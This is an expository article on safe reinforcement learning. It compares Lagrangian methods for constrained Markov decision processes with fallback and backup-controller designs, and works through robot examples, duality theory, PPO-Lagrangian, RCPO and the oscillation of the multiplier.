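# Lagrangian methods for constrained Markov decision processes compared with fallback switching in safe reinforcement learning

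## Two ways to keep a learning agent safe: cost limits and backup controllers

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with agents that learn by trial and error and must avoid doing harm, either while they learn or once they are in use. Two designs recur in its literature. The first makes safety part of the learning problem, so that the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separately counted safety cost under a limit. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and they often solve it with Lagrangian methods, which multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract it from the reward. The second leaves the learning problem unchanged and adds another controller, which takes over when the agent's next action looks dangerous. Control engineers built such systems in the 1990s for controllers that did not learn.

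### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state. The problem is a Markov decision process because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. For example, a wheeled household robot might carry cups from the kitchen to a table, through a living room with a vase on the floor. The state includes the robot's position and speed and the locations of the table and vase. The actions are motor commands. The robot receives a reward for delivering a cup, and a larger one for delivering it quickly.

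A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode (here, one trip), usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J_R(π).

Most algorithms also estimate how good states and actions are. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the robot in the kitchen doorway can expect a return of 6, and turning left would bring 7, the left turn has an advantage of 1. A learning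 algorithm that adjusts the policy directly will then make left turns more likely in that spot. The same definitions work with a cost in place of the reward.

An agent that learns by trial and error can cause harm while it learns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first it may flail at random, and it could hit someone working nearby. A barrier protects people from an arm bolted to the floor, but it doesn't work for a machine that has to move among them.

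### A limit on a separate cost

A CMDP keeps everything above and adds a second signal, the cost c(s, a), together with a number d, the cost limit. Write J_C(π) for the total cost that policy π incurs per episode on average, with or without discounting. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use the term "feasible set" for the policies that meet the limit, and assume that it contains at least one policy. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. The cost is often simple. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in a cluttered space. By default, the cost is 1 at any step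 in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event would be simpler, but it can fail to single out the best policy that meets a safety limit. Suppose the cup robot's short route past the vase gives a return of 10 and an average of 0.2 bumps per trip, while the long route round the sofa gives a return of 6 and no bumps. The owner accepts up to 0.05 bumps per trip, or one in twenty trips. If the penalty is below 20 per bump, the short route scores higher, so the robot always takes it and bumps the vase four times as often as the owner accepts. If the penalty is above 20, the robot always takes the long route. Taking the short route on a quarter of trips would meet the limit exactly and give an average return of 7, but no fixed penalty makes this policy the single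 best one. At a penalty of exactly 20, it only ties with the other two.

The example also shows why the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random between actions, which an ordinary Markov decision process never requires. A designer could work out the figure of 20 only by already knowing the returns and bump rates of both routes, which training is supposed to find out. Ray and colleagues' main objection to penalties is that a designer cannot work out the right one from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed penalty takes no account of safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. OpenAI illustrates the argument with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement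 learning the designer picks the fine, whereas in the constrained version the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

The cost limit also marks what Ray and colleagues call a saturation point, past which a further fall in the measured cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. Safety requirements generally have such a point, and below it the agent has no reason to give up any more return. In an ordinary trade-off, such as speed against fuel, every litre saved is worth something, however few the car already uses. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) repeats the observation and notes that multi-objective reinforcement learning, which balances several goals without a limit on any of them, has no direct equivalent. The argument is convincing for scuffed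 furniture or motor wear. It is less convincing for injuries to people, where the limit d records a tolerated risk and few designers would say that any positive rate satisfies the requirement.

The standing objection to cost limits is that someone still has to write the cost function. If the designer leaves out some kind of harm, the agent can stay within its limit and still do that harm, so the difficulty of specifying good behaviour has only moved from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that costs, like rewards, can be learned from human data, and they conjecture that a learned cost will carry over between tasks better than a learned reward. For example, a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is assembling. Reusing costs this way would be convenient, but it doesn't prevent harms that the cost function leaves out.

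The constrained Markov decision process comes from operations research. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within stated bounds. The motivating problems came from telecommunications. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that networks had begun to carry voice, video and data together, and some offered each session a contract with bounds on delay and lost data. A controller that decides which calls to admit must honour those contracts while carrying as much traffic as possible. The 1999 book solves such problems by linear programming and by a Lagrangian approach. Linear programming gives an exact answer when the transition probabilities are known and there are not too many states. A robot that learns from experience does not know these probabilities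 and has too many states, so safe reinforcement learning has adopted the problem formulation more than the linear programming solution.

### Backup controllers

A fallback scheme uses two policies. The task policy, trained for reward, proposes an action at every step, and a switching rule tests it. If the action passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, the robot carries out the action of a backup policy, which is meant to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. Engineers may design the backup by hand, for instance as a controller that brakes and stands still, or train it. The switching rule may use a model of the physics or a safety critic, which is a learned estimate of future safety cost or of the chance of a future violation.

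These choices determine what a designer must have before the scheme can run. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) compares the requirements of the main families. Classical fallback switching needs a runtime monitor and a certified backup controller. Shielding, which rejects or replaces actions that break a formal safety specification, needs the specification and some model of the system. Recovery methods need either a safety critic and a recovery policy or a dynamics model and a planner. Constrained reinforcement learning needs much less, only a reward, a cost signal and a limit.

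The classical backup-controller design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) present in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They developed it for plants and defence systems whose operators were afraid to upgrade their software. They describe a factory that never adopted a change that had clearly improved yield and quality in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped the whole process. Running identical copies of the software on several computers doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy has the same ones. Simplex instead runs different controllers side by side and judges them by how the plant behaves. The designers divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which are neither. They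 demonstrated the system on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a computer keeps upright, and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran, which did not degrade the control.

Lui Sha's later paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a sorting program, in which a fast routine that nobody can verify runs beside a slow one with a proof of correctness. The system checks whether the fast routine's output is in order, which takes little time, and uses the slow routine if the check fails or the fast one is late, so the result is always correct. A control command can rarely be checked so clearly, because it may be impossible to determine whether the command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether the state after the command would still lie within the stability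 margin. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which have been used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

A learned policy suits the role of the unverified component very well. A trusted component is harder to find, because many robots have no equivalent of the 747's control laws, and a backup that is itself trained has no proof of safety.

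The word "fallback" is also used more broadly. Malaniya and colleagues' method, CALF-Wrapper, also switches between a learned policy and a fallback policy, but its fallback is meant to make sure the system reaches a goal and stays at it. It does not detect or prevent safety violations.

### What kind of safety each design offers

An agent that is safe at deployment may have behaved very unsafely during training. This hardly matters if all the training takes place in a simulator, but if a robot learns in a real living room, every collision counts. Ray and colleagues therefore measure both whether the final policy meets the cost limit and the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that training episodes met the limit on average. Ray and colleagues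 acknowledge that a run whose cost swings violently can have the same rate as a steady one.

Lagrangian methods give weak assurance of safety during training. Spoor and colleagues say these methods approach the cost limit over time without strictly enforcing it, and they consider it an open choice whether to judge the methods by their violations during training or by the best policy it produces. A fallback scheme can protect the agent from its first step if the backup controller and switching rule already exist. If these are also learned, they need data about danger, and at least one method begins training its safety critic on recorded examples of violations.

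The CMDP's limit applies to an average over episodes, but some requirements must hold at every step. For example, a motor may burn out the first time it exceeds a certain torque. Kushwaha and colleagues call such a requirement an instantaneous constraint. It is much harder to learn, and they report that practitioners often enforce it from outside the policy. An average limit also allows harm to be concentrated in one situation. The cup robot could drive faultlessly on nineteen trips, hit the child sitting on the floor on the twentieth, and still meet its limit of one bump in twenty trips. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, object to the CMDP on these grounds and propose constraints on every state the agent can reach. A compromise within the CMDP is to limit the probability of failure. If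 the cost is 1 on entering a failure state, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted J_C(π) is the probability of failure, and d caps it. Under a limit of 0.01, one episode in a hundred may still end in a crash.

The two approaches also differ in which parts of the system provide safety. After constrained training, the policy runs alone, so any safe behavior comes from its learned parameters. In a fallback scheme, safety depends on the combination of task policy, backup controller and switching rule, and the task policy may be unsafe by itself. If the safety argument rests only on the backup and the switching rule, engineers can replace the task policy with a better one without changing that argument. With a constrained policy, they have to retrain and retest for every such change.

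### The cup robot under each design

Suppose a company wants to sell the cup robot and tries it both ways. For the cost-limit design, its engineers define a bump as one unit of cost, set the limit at 0.05 per trip and start training, preferably in a simulator. Early on, the robot often knocks over the vase. The algorithm raises the penalty for bumps until their average falls to the limit. The robot learns for itself how to meet that limit, perhaps by taking a wider curve, slowing down near the vase, or using the long route some of the time. Once training ends, the policy controls the robot alone. If the family then buys a dog, which the simulator never included, there is no second controller to stop the robot.

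For the backup design, the engineers write a controller that brakes and backs away, and a rule that switches to it whenever the robot's next command would leave it unable to stop before hitting an obstacle. They train the task policy on deliveries alone. It learns to drive straight past the vase at full speed because that is the fastest way to the table. On each trip, the backup brakes, backs off and returns control to the task policy, which heads for the vase again. The dog is safe if the sensors detect it and the braking distance is correct. However, the robot may deliver slowly, or shuttle back and forth in front of the vase and never deliver the cup. The engineers could train the robot with the backup switched on so that it learns which routes lead to interruptions, or loosen the rule and accept that the robot will sometimes brake too late.

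## How a Lagrange multiplier turns a cost limit into a price

For the cup robot, the critical penalty was 20 per bump, which its engineers could not have known before training. Lagrangian methods search for the critical penalty during training. They charge the agent a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. They raise the price while the agent's average cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 1958 work on nonlinear programming, which proposed taking uphill steps in the decision variables and downhill steps in the prices.

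### The Lagrangian and its dual

For a policy π and a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The formula comes from rewriting the limit as a game. Suppose an opponent may choose λ after seeing the policy, and wants L to be as small as possible. If the policy overspends, J_C(π) − d is positive, and the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, a positive λ can only add to L, so the opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves L = J_R(π). A policy therefore scores its full return if it meets the limit and minus infinity if it doesn't. The CMDP is the same problem as

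maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

Lagrangian methods swap the order. They fix λ, find the best policy for it, and then look for the λ that makes the result smallest. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, and what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can work on. The value of that problem, as a function of the price, is the dual function:

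D(λ) = maximum over π of L(π, λ).

P* is the best return that any policy can get within the limit. D(λ) is never below P*, because the policy that achieves P* is one of the candidates in the maximum, and its L is at least its return. Each λ thus gives an upper bound on P*, and the dual problem is to find the lowest bound, D*. For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum above D*. The dual problem also has only one λ per limit, so a CMDP with three limits has a three-dimensional dual problem even if the policy is a network with millions of parameters.

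The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. If it is positive, swapping the order of maximization and minimization has changed the problem, and the best multiplier no longer corresponds to the best admissible policy.

### A courier with two routes

A robot courier has two routes to its customer. The short one gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the long one gives a reward of 4 and no cost. The limit is an average cost of 0.25 per trip. If the courier takes the short route with probability p, then J_R = 4 + 6p and J_C = p. The best it can do within the limit is p = 0.25, for an average return of 5.5. The Lagrangian is

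L(p, λ) = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.25) = 4 + 0.25λ + (6 − λ)p.

The value of p that maximizes L depends on the sign of 6 − λ. When λ is below 6, raising p raises L, so the courier always takes the short route and D(λ) = 10 − 0.75λ. When λ is above 6, raising p lowers L, so the courier never takes the short route and D(λ) = 4 + 0.25λ.

| Price λ | Best choice at that price | Average cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
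| 0 | always short | 1 | 10 |
| 5.9 | always short | 1 | 5.575 |
| 6 | any mixture | anything from 0 to 1 | 5.5 |
| 6.1 | always long | 0 | 5.525 |
| 8 | always long | 0 | 6 |

The lowest value of D is 5.5, at λ* = 6. It equals the best return within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

The figure of 6 is a price because if the courier's owner relaxed the limit from 0.25 to 0.26, the best return would rise from 5.5 to 5.56, which is 6 units of return per unit of cost. In general, λ* is the slope of the best achievable return plotted against the limit, so engineers can take a high multiplier as a sign that a slightly looser limit would gain a lot of return. If the limit were above 1, it would rule nothing out, and λ* would be 0.

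### Why the duality gap is zero

The courier makes a single choice. In a problem with many steps, the return is not a concave function of the policy, so we would normally expect a duality gap. Averaging two good policies can produce a bad one. Suppose a robot can get round a pillar by turning left twice or right twice. If the engineers average the two policies' action probabilities in every state, the robot turns left or right at random each time, and half the time it undoes its first turn and hits the pillar.

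The difficulty goes away if one describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The discounted visit frequency, also called the occupation measure, is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at time t).

The expected return is then the sum of ρ(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ. The frequencies must also be consistent with the environment, since the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else, and these conditions are linear too. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program. Its solution gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. For the robot at the pillar, averaging the frequencies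 of the two plans gives a policy that picks a side at random and then keeps to it, because only the left-turning plan visits the state that follows a left turn.

Linear programs have no duality gap. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, established this for the linear program of a CMDP and its dual under suitable conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved it for continuous states and actions, the usual case in robotics. In their proof, averaging the visit frequencies of the best policy for a tight limit and the best policy for a loose one gives a third policy whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a classical theorem of convex analysis then gives D* = P*. The proof assumes bounded rewards and costs,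 and also Slater's condition, that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The courier's long route satisfies this condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 0.25.

With one limit, checking whether an admissible policy exists is simple in principle. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests solving an ordinary Markov decision process for the constrained signal alone and comparing the result with the limit. If even the policy with the lowest cost exceeds the limit, D has no minimum and the multiplier grows without bound. Roy and colleagues deliberately created this case by requiring a simulated video-game agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing, the estimates of future reward and cost diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed. To prevent this, they rescaled the multipliers so that they always sum to less than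 1.

An optimal policy usually has to randomise, but only a little. According to *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), a problem with M limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a non-random policy. A courier with twenty routes and one limit would need to mix only two of them. Some designers will not accept even that, because a vehicle's random choices are hard to explain after an accident. Their problem is much harder. The blog post shows that even deciding whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

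### What a neural network changes

In duality theory, the optimisation is over all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure this shortfall with a number ε. A network has accuracy ε if, for every policy, some setting of its parameters gives action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most ε in total in each state. These differences could build up over a long episode, but the researchers prove that the visit frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.1.

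From this they show that the lowest value of the dual function, computed with the network's policies only, falls short of P* by at most an amount proportional to ε. This amount also grows as γ approaches 1 and as the multiplier for a slightly stricter version of the problem gets larger. If no policy can meet the stricter limit, that multiplier is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for limits close to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, which are the limits a cautious designer might want.

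An experiment also tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the agent got 10 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when a single policy-gradient step (a small change to the policy in the direction that raises its score) replaced the exact solution. Forcing the policy to treat neighboring squares alike widened the gap, and at the coarsest setting the agent never learned the task. The experiment used a lookup table of states and actions, so it provides only indirect evidence about deep networks.

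Paternain and colleagues concede that the networks in common use generally lack the accuracy the theorem requires. Such a network typically outputs the mean of a bell curve over actions, and sometimes the variance. Suppose the courier must choose a steering angle, with the short route to the left and the long one to the right. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot put a quarter of the probability on the left and the rest on the right. Centering it between the two may send the courier into a wall. In the extreme case, where a network can represent only "always short" and "always long", the best return within the limit is 4, but the minimum of the dual function is still 5.5. A network can therefore have a nearly perfect dual value even when none of the policies it can represent achieves that value within the limit.

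The theory also requires the learning algorithm to get within some fixed distance of the best policy for every value of the multiplier. In deep reinforcement learning, there is usually no way to check this.

### The right price does not determine the policy

When the duality gap is zero, finding the optimal value of a CMDP is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple search for the multipliers. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spells out the inference that the same is true of the whole problem, but this fails for the policy. In the courier table, every mixture of the two routes scores 5.5 at λ = 6, including "always short", whose cost is four times the limit, and "always long", which gives up 1.5 of return. Training an ordinary algorithm with this multiplier therefore need not produce p = 0.25.

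*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she might as well always play rock. But if Bob can change his strategy, he will start playing paper, so Alice's only safe choice is to mix all three moves equally. In the same way, p = 0.25 is the only response to λ = 6 that would keep the price steady, because any other average cost would push λ up or down. Solving the CMDP therefore requires the policy and the price to settle together, which is why the standard algorithms update both throughout training instead of finding λ* and training once at that price.

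### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues included among the baselines for Safety Gym, is the usual form of this idea. It builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the policy can change in one update. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, sets out the method. One round goes as follows.

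1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost at every step. The average total cost per episode is the estimate of J_C. OmniSafe's example uses 20,000 steps per batch, or twenty episodes of 1,000 steps.
2. Use two learned value functions, called critics, to estimate two advantages for each recorded action, A_R for reward and A_C for cost.
3. Combine them into A = A_R − λA_C.
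4. Update the policy with PPO, using A in place of the ordinary advantage, and refit both critics to the new data.
5. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the learning rate of the multiplier.

Suppose that λ is 2 and that cutting a corner has A_R = 1.5 and A_C = 0.5. The combined advantage is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the update makes cutting the corner more likely. Suppose also that the batch averaged a cost of 40 per episode against a limit of 25, and that η is 0.1. The multiplier then rises by 0.1 × (40 − 25) = 1.5, to 3.5. If the action has the same advantages in the next round, its combined advantage is 1.5 − 3.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the update makes it less likely. No one has to label the dangerous corners, because the cost critic estimates which actions raise the cost, and the multiplier sets the weight of that estimate against reward.

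The limit d appears only in step 5. It drops out of step 3 because λd is the same for every policy. The maximum with 0 keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm. The two critics usually discount future rewards and costs, but the multiplier update uses the undiscounted total cost per episode, so a limit of 25 means 25 unsafe steps per episode. OmniSafe's text puts the multiplier update after the policy update, although its list of functions reverses the order. In both orders, the new λ depends on the episodes just collected.

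Designers no longer have to choose a penalty, but they must still choose a starting value for λ and a learning rate. OmniSafe warns that the method is sensitive to both. The return may be poor if either is too large, and the agent may exceed the limit if they are too small.

Even so, this choice is much easier than setting penalties by hand, especially with several limits. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, avoiding lava and not running out of energy, and tried seven fixed penalties for each requirement. Two of the 49 combinations for two requirements gave a policy that met both and did the task well, but none of the 343 combinations for all three requirements did.

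Spoor and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with the best fixed one. They trained agents over a wide range of fixed multipliers on four navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and ten random seeds, and found the multiplier at which the cost met the limit. This value differed from task to task, and higher values reduced the return. PPO-Lagrangian, which adapts the multiplier during training, matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. In duality theory, λ* is the right multiplier for a policy that has finished learning, but the theory doesn't determine which multiplier is best during training. Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to the very different course that training takes when the multiplier starts low and changes.

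### Why the price should change more slowly than the policy

Step 5 moves the price λ in proportion to the overspend J_C − d. This is the right direction if the policy that produced the overspend is the best one for the current λ, because the slope of D at λ is then exactly −(J_C − d). This result is the envelope theorem of mathematical economics. A small change in λ also changes the best policy, but we can ignore that change because near a maximum a small change of policy has almost no effect on L. At λ = 2, for example, the courier always takes the short route and overspends by 0.75, and D(λ) = 10 − 0.75λ has a slope of −0.75. Raising λ in proportion to the overspend therefore moves downhill on D, which is convex, so a series of such steps leads to λ*.

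If the policy has not yet adjusted to the latest price, the amount by which cost exceeds the limit reflects the agent's behavior under an earlier price. The price may then keep rising after it is high enough, which is one source of the oscillation common in these methods.

The most direct way to avoid this is to train the policy almost to completion before each change in λ. Paternain and colleagues analyse such a procedure and bound the number of changes it needs, but each change requires a whole reinforcement learning run. Updating both together, with much smaller steps for λ, takes less computation. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed a method of this kind with the envelope theorem and the theory of stochastic approximation on several timescales. In that theory, the step sizes for the policy and for λ both shrink towards zero,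 slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The step size for λ also shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the policy's goes to zero. For example, the step sizes at iteration k could be 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy. λ is then nearly constant during each policy update, and by the time it has moved noticeably, the policy has nearly caught up.

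*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* objects that this arrangement makes the wrong variable converge. Only the slowly changing λ settles at its correct value, while the policy keeps swinging between extremes. If the courier responds perfectly to every price and η is 0.4, then at λ = 5.95 it takes the short route, overspends by 0.75, and the price rises to 6.25. It then takes the long route for three rounds, and the price falls by 0.1 each time until it is back at 5.95. Over the four rounds the courier takes the short route a quarter of the time, as it should, but no single round produces the right policy. Whichever policy the engineers save at the end will be "always short" or "always long".

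The blog post recommends the opposite, updating the price faster than the policy, and its simulation of a problem with one state and two actions supports this. The policy converged, but slowly and with oscillations that the post calls worrying, and the post notes the lack of a known complete analysis. Ding, Wei and colleagues, also concerned about oscillation, have since developed methods that update the policy and the price on a single timescale.

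The objection holds for an agent that jumps to the best response, and it should worry anyone who deploys the last policy of a training run without testing it. It is less clear how strongly it applies to PPO-Lagrangian, whose network changes gradually. The network passes through intermediate mixtures and may stay near one if the multiplier reverses direction soon enough. Implementations also tend to keep their learning rates constant, so the convergence theorems do not strictly apply to them in either order.

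### RCPO

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, a variant that uses one critic instead of two. The critic learns the value of the penalised reward r − λc directly, so the method is easy to add to an existing algorithm because only the reward changes. With separate critics, a new λ only changes the weights in the sum A_R − λA_C, and both estimates stay valid. In RCPO, each new λ changes the value the critic must predict. RCPO therefore updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest.

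RCPO also separates the signal that guides the policy from the limit the designer cares about. Critics learn from a recursive relation in which the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Average torque over an episode doesn't fit that relation, so RCPO trains the critic on a discounted sum of torque instead, and updates λ from the actual average torque in complete episodes.

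Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit, provided that every local minimum of the stand-in cost also meets it. This is plausible for torque, because a robot that applies none is within any limit, and the proof requires that learning can reach such a policy from any starting point. The theorem does not guarantee the best return among policies that meet the limit, so a robot that learns to stand still would be consistent with it.

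In the main RCPO experiment, six simulated robots had to move while keeping average torque below 25%. A fixed penalty that worked for one robot did not always work for another. At λ = 0.1, the four-legged Ant used 16.6% and moved well, the Humanoid exceeded the limit at 28.5%, and the HalfCheetah used about 14% but earned a reward of −0.4, which means it was not doing the task. RCPO raised the HalfCheetah's reward to 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit, and its results for two of the other robots were also slightly over. On the Walker, a fixed penalty of 0.1 led to less torque and more reward than RCPO. In a separate test, a simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid without hitting rocks, and RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a method that optimised the Lagrangian directly.

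### Off-policy versions

PPO learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC (soft actor-critic) keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, so they need far less interaction with the environment. The critics and the policy can learn from old data because an action's consequences in a given state do not depend on which policy chose it. The multiplier update cannot use old data, because J_C in step 5 has to be the average cost of the current policy. An estimate from the whole buffer would include the behavior of much earlier and perhaps much less safe policies, and would keep the multiplier high because of violations the agent no longer commits.

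Roy and colleagues' SAC-Lagrangian trains the policy and the critics on random samples from the replay buffer, but updates the multipliers using only the most recent transitions. It has a separate critic for the reward and for each cost, so that changing a multiplier doesn't disrupt the critics' targets.

SAC normally updates the policy after every step in the environment, which leaves only one step of experience from the current policy, far too little to estimate an average cost. Freezing the policy until enough data has accumulated would lose SAC's main advantage. In a small test arena, Roy and colleagues compromised by updating the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using the last 2,000 transitions. Some of that data is slightly out of date because the policy changes about ten times in the meantime. When they had updated the multipliers very often from a large set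 of older samples, the multipliers overshot badly and did not settle. In a much larger game world, they updated the multipliers at every step from the last 5,000 transitions, but with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.03.

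## Overshoot and oscillation of the multiplier, and the attempts to cure them

Suppose the courier starts with λ = 0 and a learning rate η of 2. After every trip it switches immediately to the best route for the new λ, taking the short route if the two tie. A short trip exceeds the limit of 0.25 by 0.75, so λ rises by 1.5. A long trip falls below the limit by 0.25, so λ drops by 0.5.

| Trip | Price λ | Route | Cost | New price |
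|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | short | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | short | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | short | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | short (tie) | 1 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | long | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | long | 0 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 6.5 | long | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 6 | short (tie) | 1 | 7.5 |

From trip 9 on, the prices cycle through 6, 7.5, 7 and 6.5. On the first five trips, and on one trip in four after that, the courier follows a policy whose average cost is four times the limit. Over a long run, the average cost approaches 0.25 and the average return approaches 5.5, but the courier doesn't follow the right policy on any single trip.

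### Why the price reacts late and then swings

As long as the multiplier λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum, over all past updates, of the agent's cost minus its limit. It therefore rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this update in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* as a pure integral controller, meaning that its output depends only on the accumulated error. A heater controlled this way would still be running at full power when a cold room reached the right temperature, because the accumulated error starts to fall only once the room is too warm.

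Changing the learning rate doesn't remove the problem. With η = 0.2 the multiplier peaks at only 6.15, but the courier makes 41 short trips before its first long one. With η = 8 it makes only two short trips first, but the multiplier then rises to 12. In every case the courier still ends up taking one short trip in four.

So far, the courier has responded to the multiplier instantly. If it instead acts on the multiplier's value from two trips earlier, its first seven trips are all short, the multiplier peaks at 10.5, and the courier settles into a cycle of three short trips followed by nine long ones. The share of short trips is the same as before, but they now come in runs.

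A learned policy can lag much further behind. In one experiment in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. The multiplier for one of the two required regions passed its critical value of 1 after about 382,000 short training episodes. The policy did not switch to that region until about 8,000 episodes later, because it first had to relearn what to do there. Meanwhile, the multiplier and the shortfall both kept growing.

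### What a guarantee about the average covers

The running total also explains why the courier meets its budget on average in the long run. If λ starts at 0, the total overspend over T trips is at most λ/η, where λ is the multiplier after the last trip, so the average overspend is at most λ/(ηT). After 100 trips the courier's multiplier is 6, and its average overspend is 6/(2 × 100) = 0.03. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, λ/(ηT) shrinks towards zero as T grows, however badly some of the individual policies behave.

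According to Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, convergence theorems for primal-dual methods typically apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training uniformly at random. After enough iterations, the mixture's expected return comes within any chosen error of the best, and its expected cost comes within that error of the limit. To deploy the mixture, engineers would have to store every policy that training produced.

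Suppose a company equips 100 courier robots by drawing one policy for each from the last four in the cycle. About 25 robots will always take the short route and 75 never will. The fleet meets the limit on average, but anyone living on the short route of one of those 25 robots will see four times the accepted cost on every trip. If each robot draws a new policy before every trip, it also meets the limit on its own average, but it has to store all four networks. Averaging the networks' parameters is no substitute, because a network with the average parameters does not in general behave like the average of the policies.

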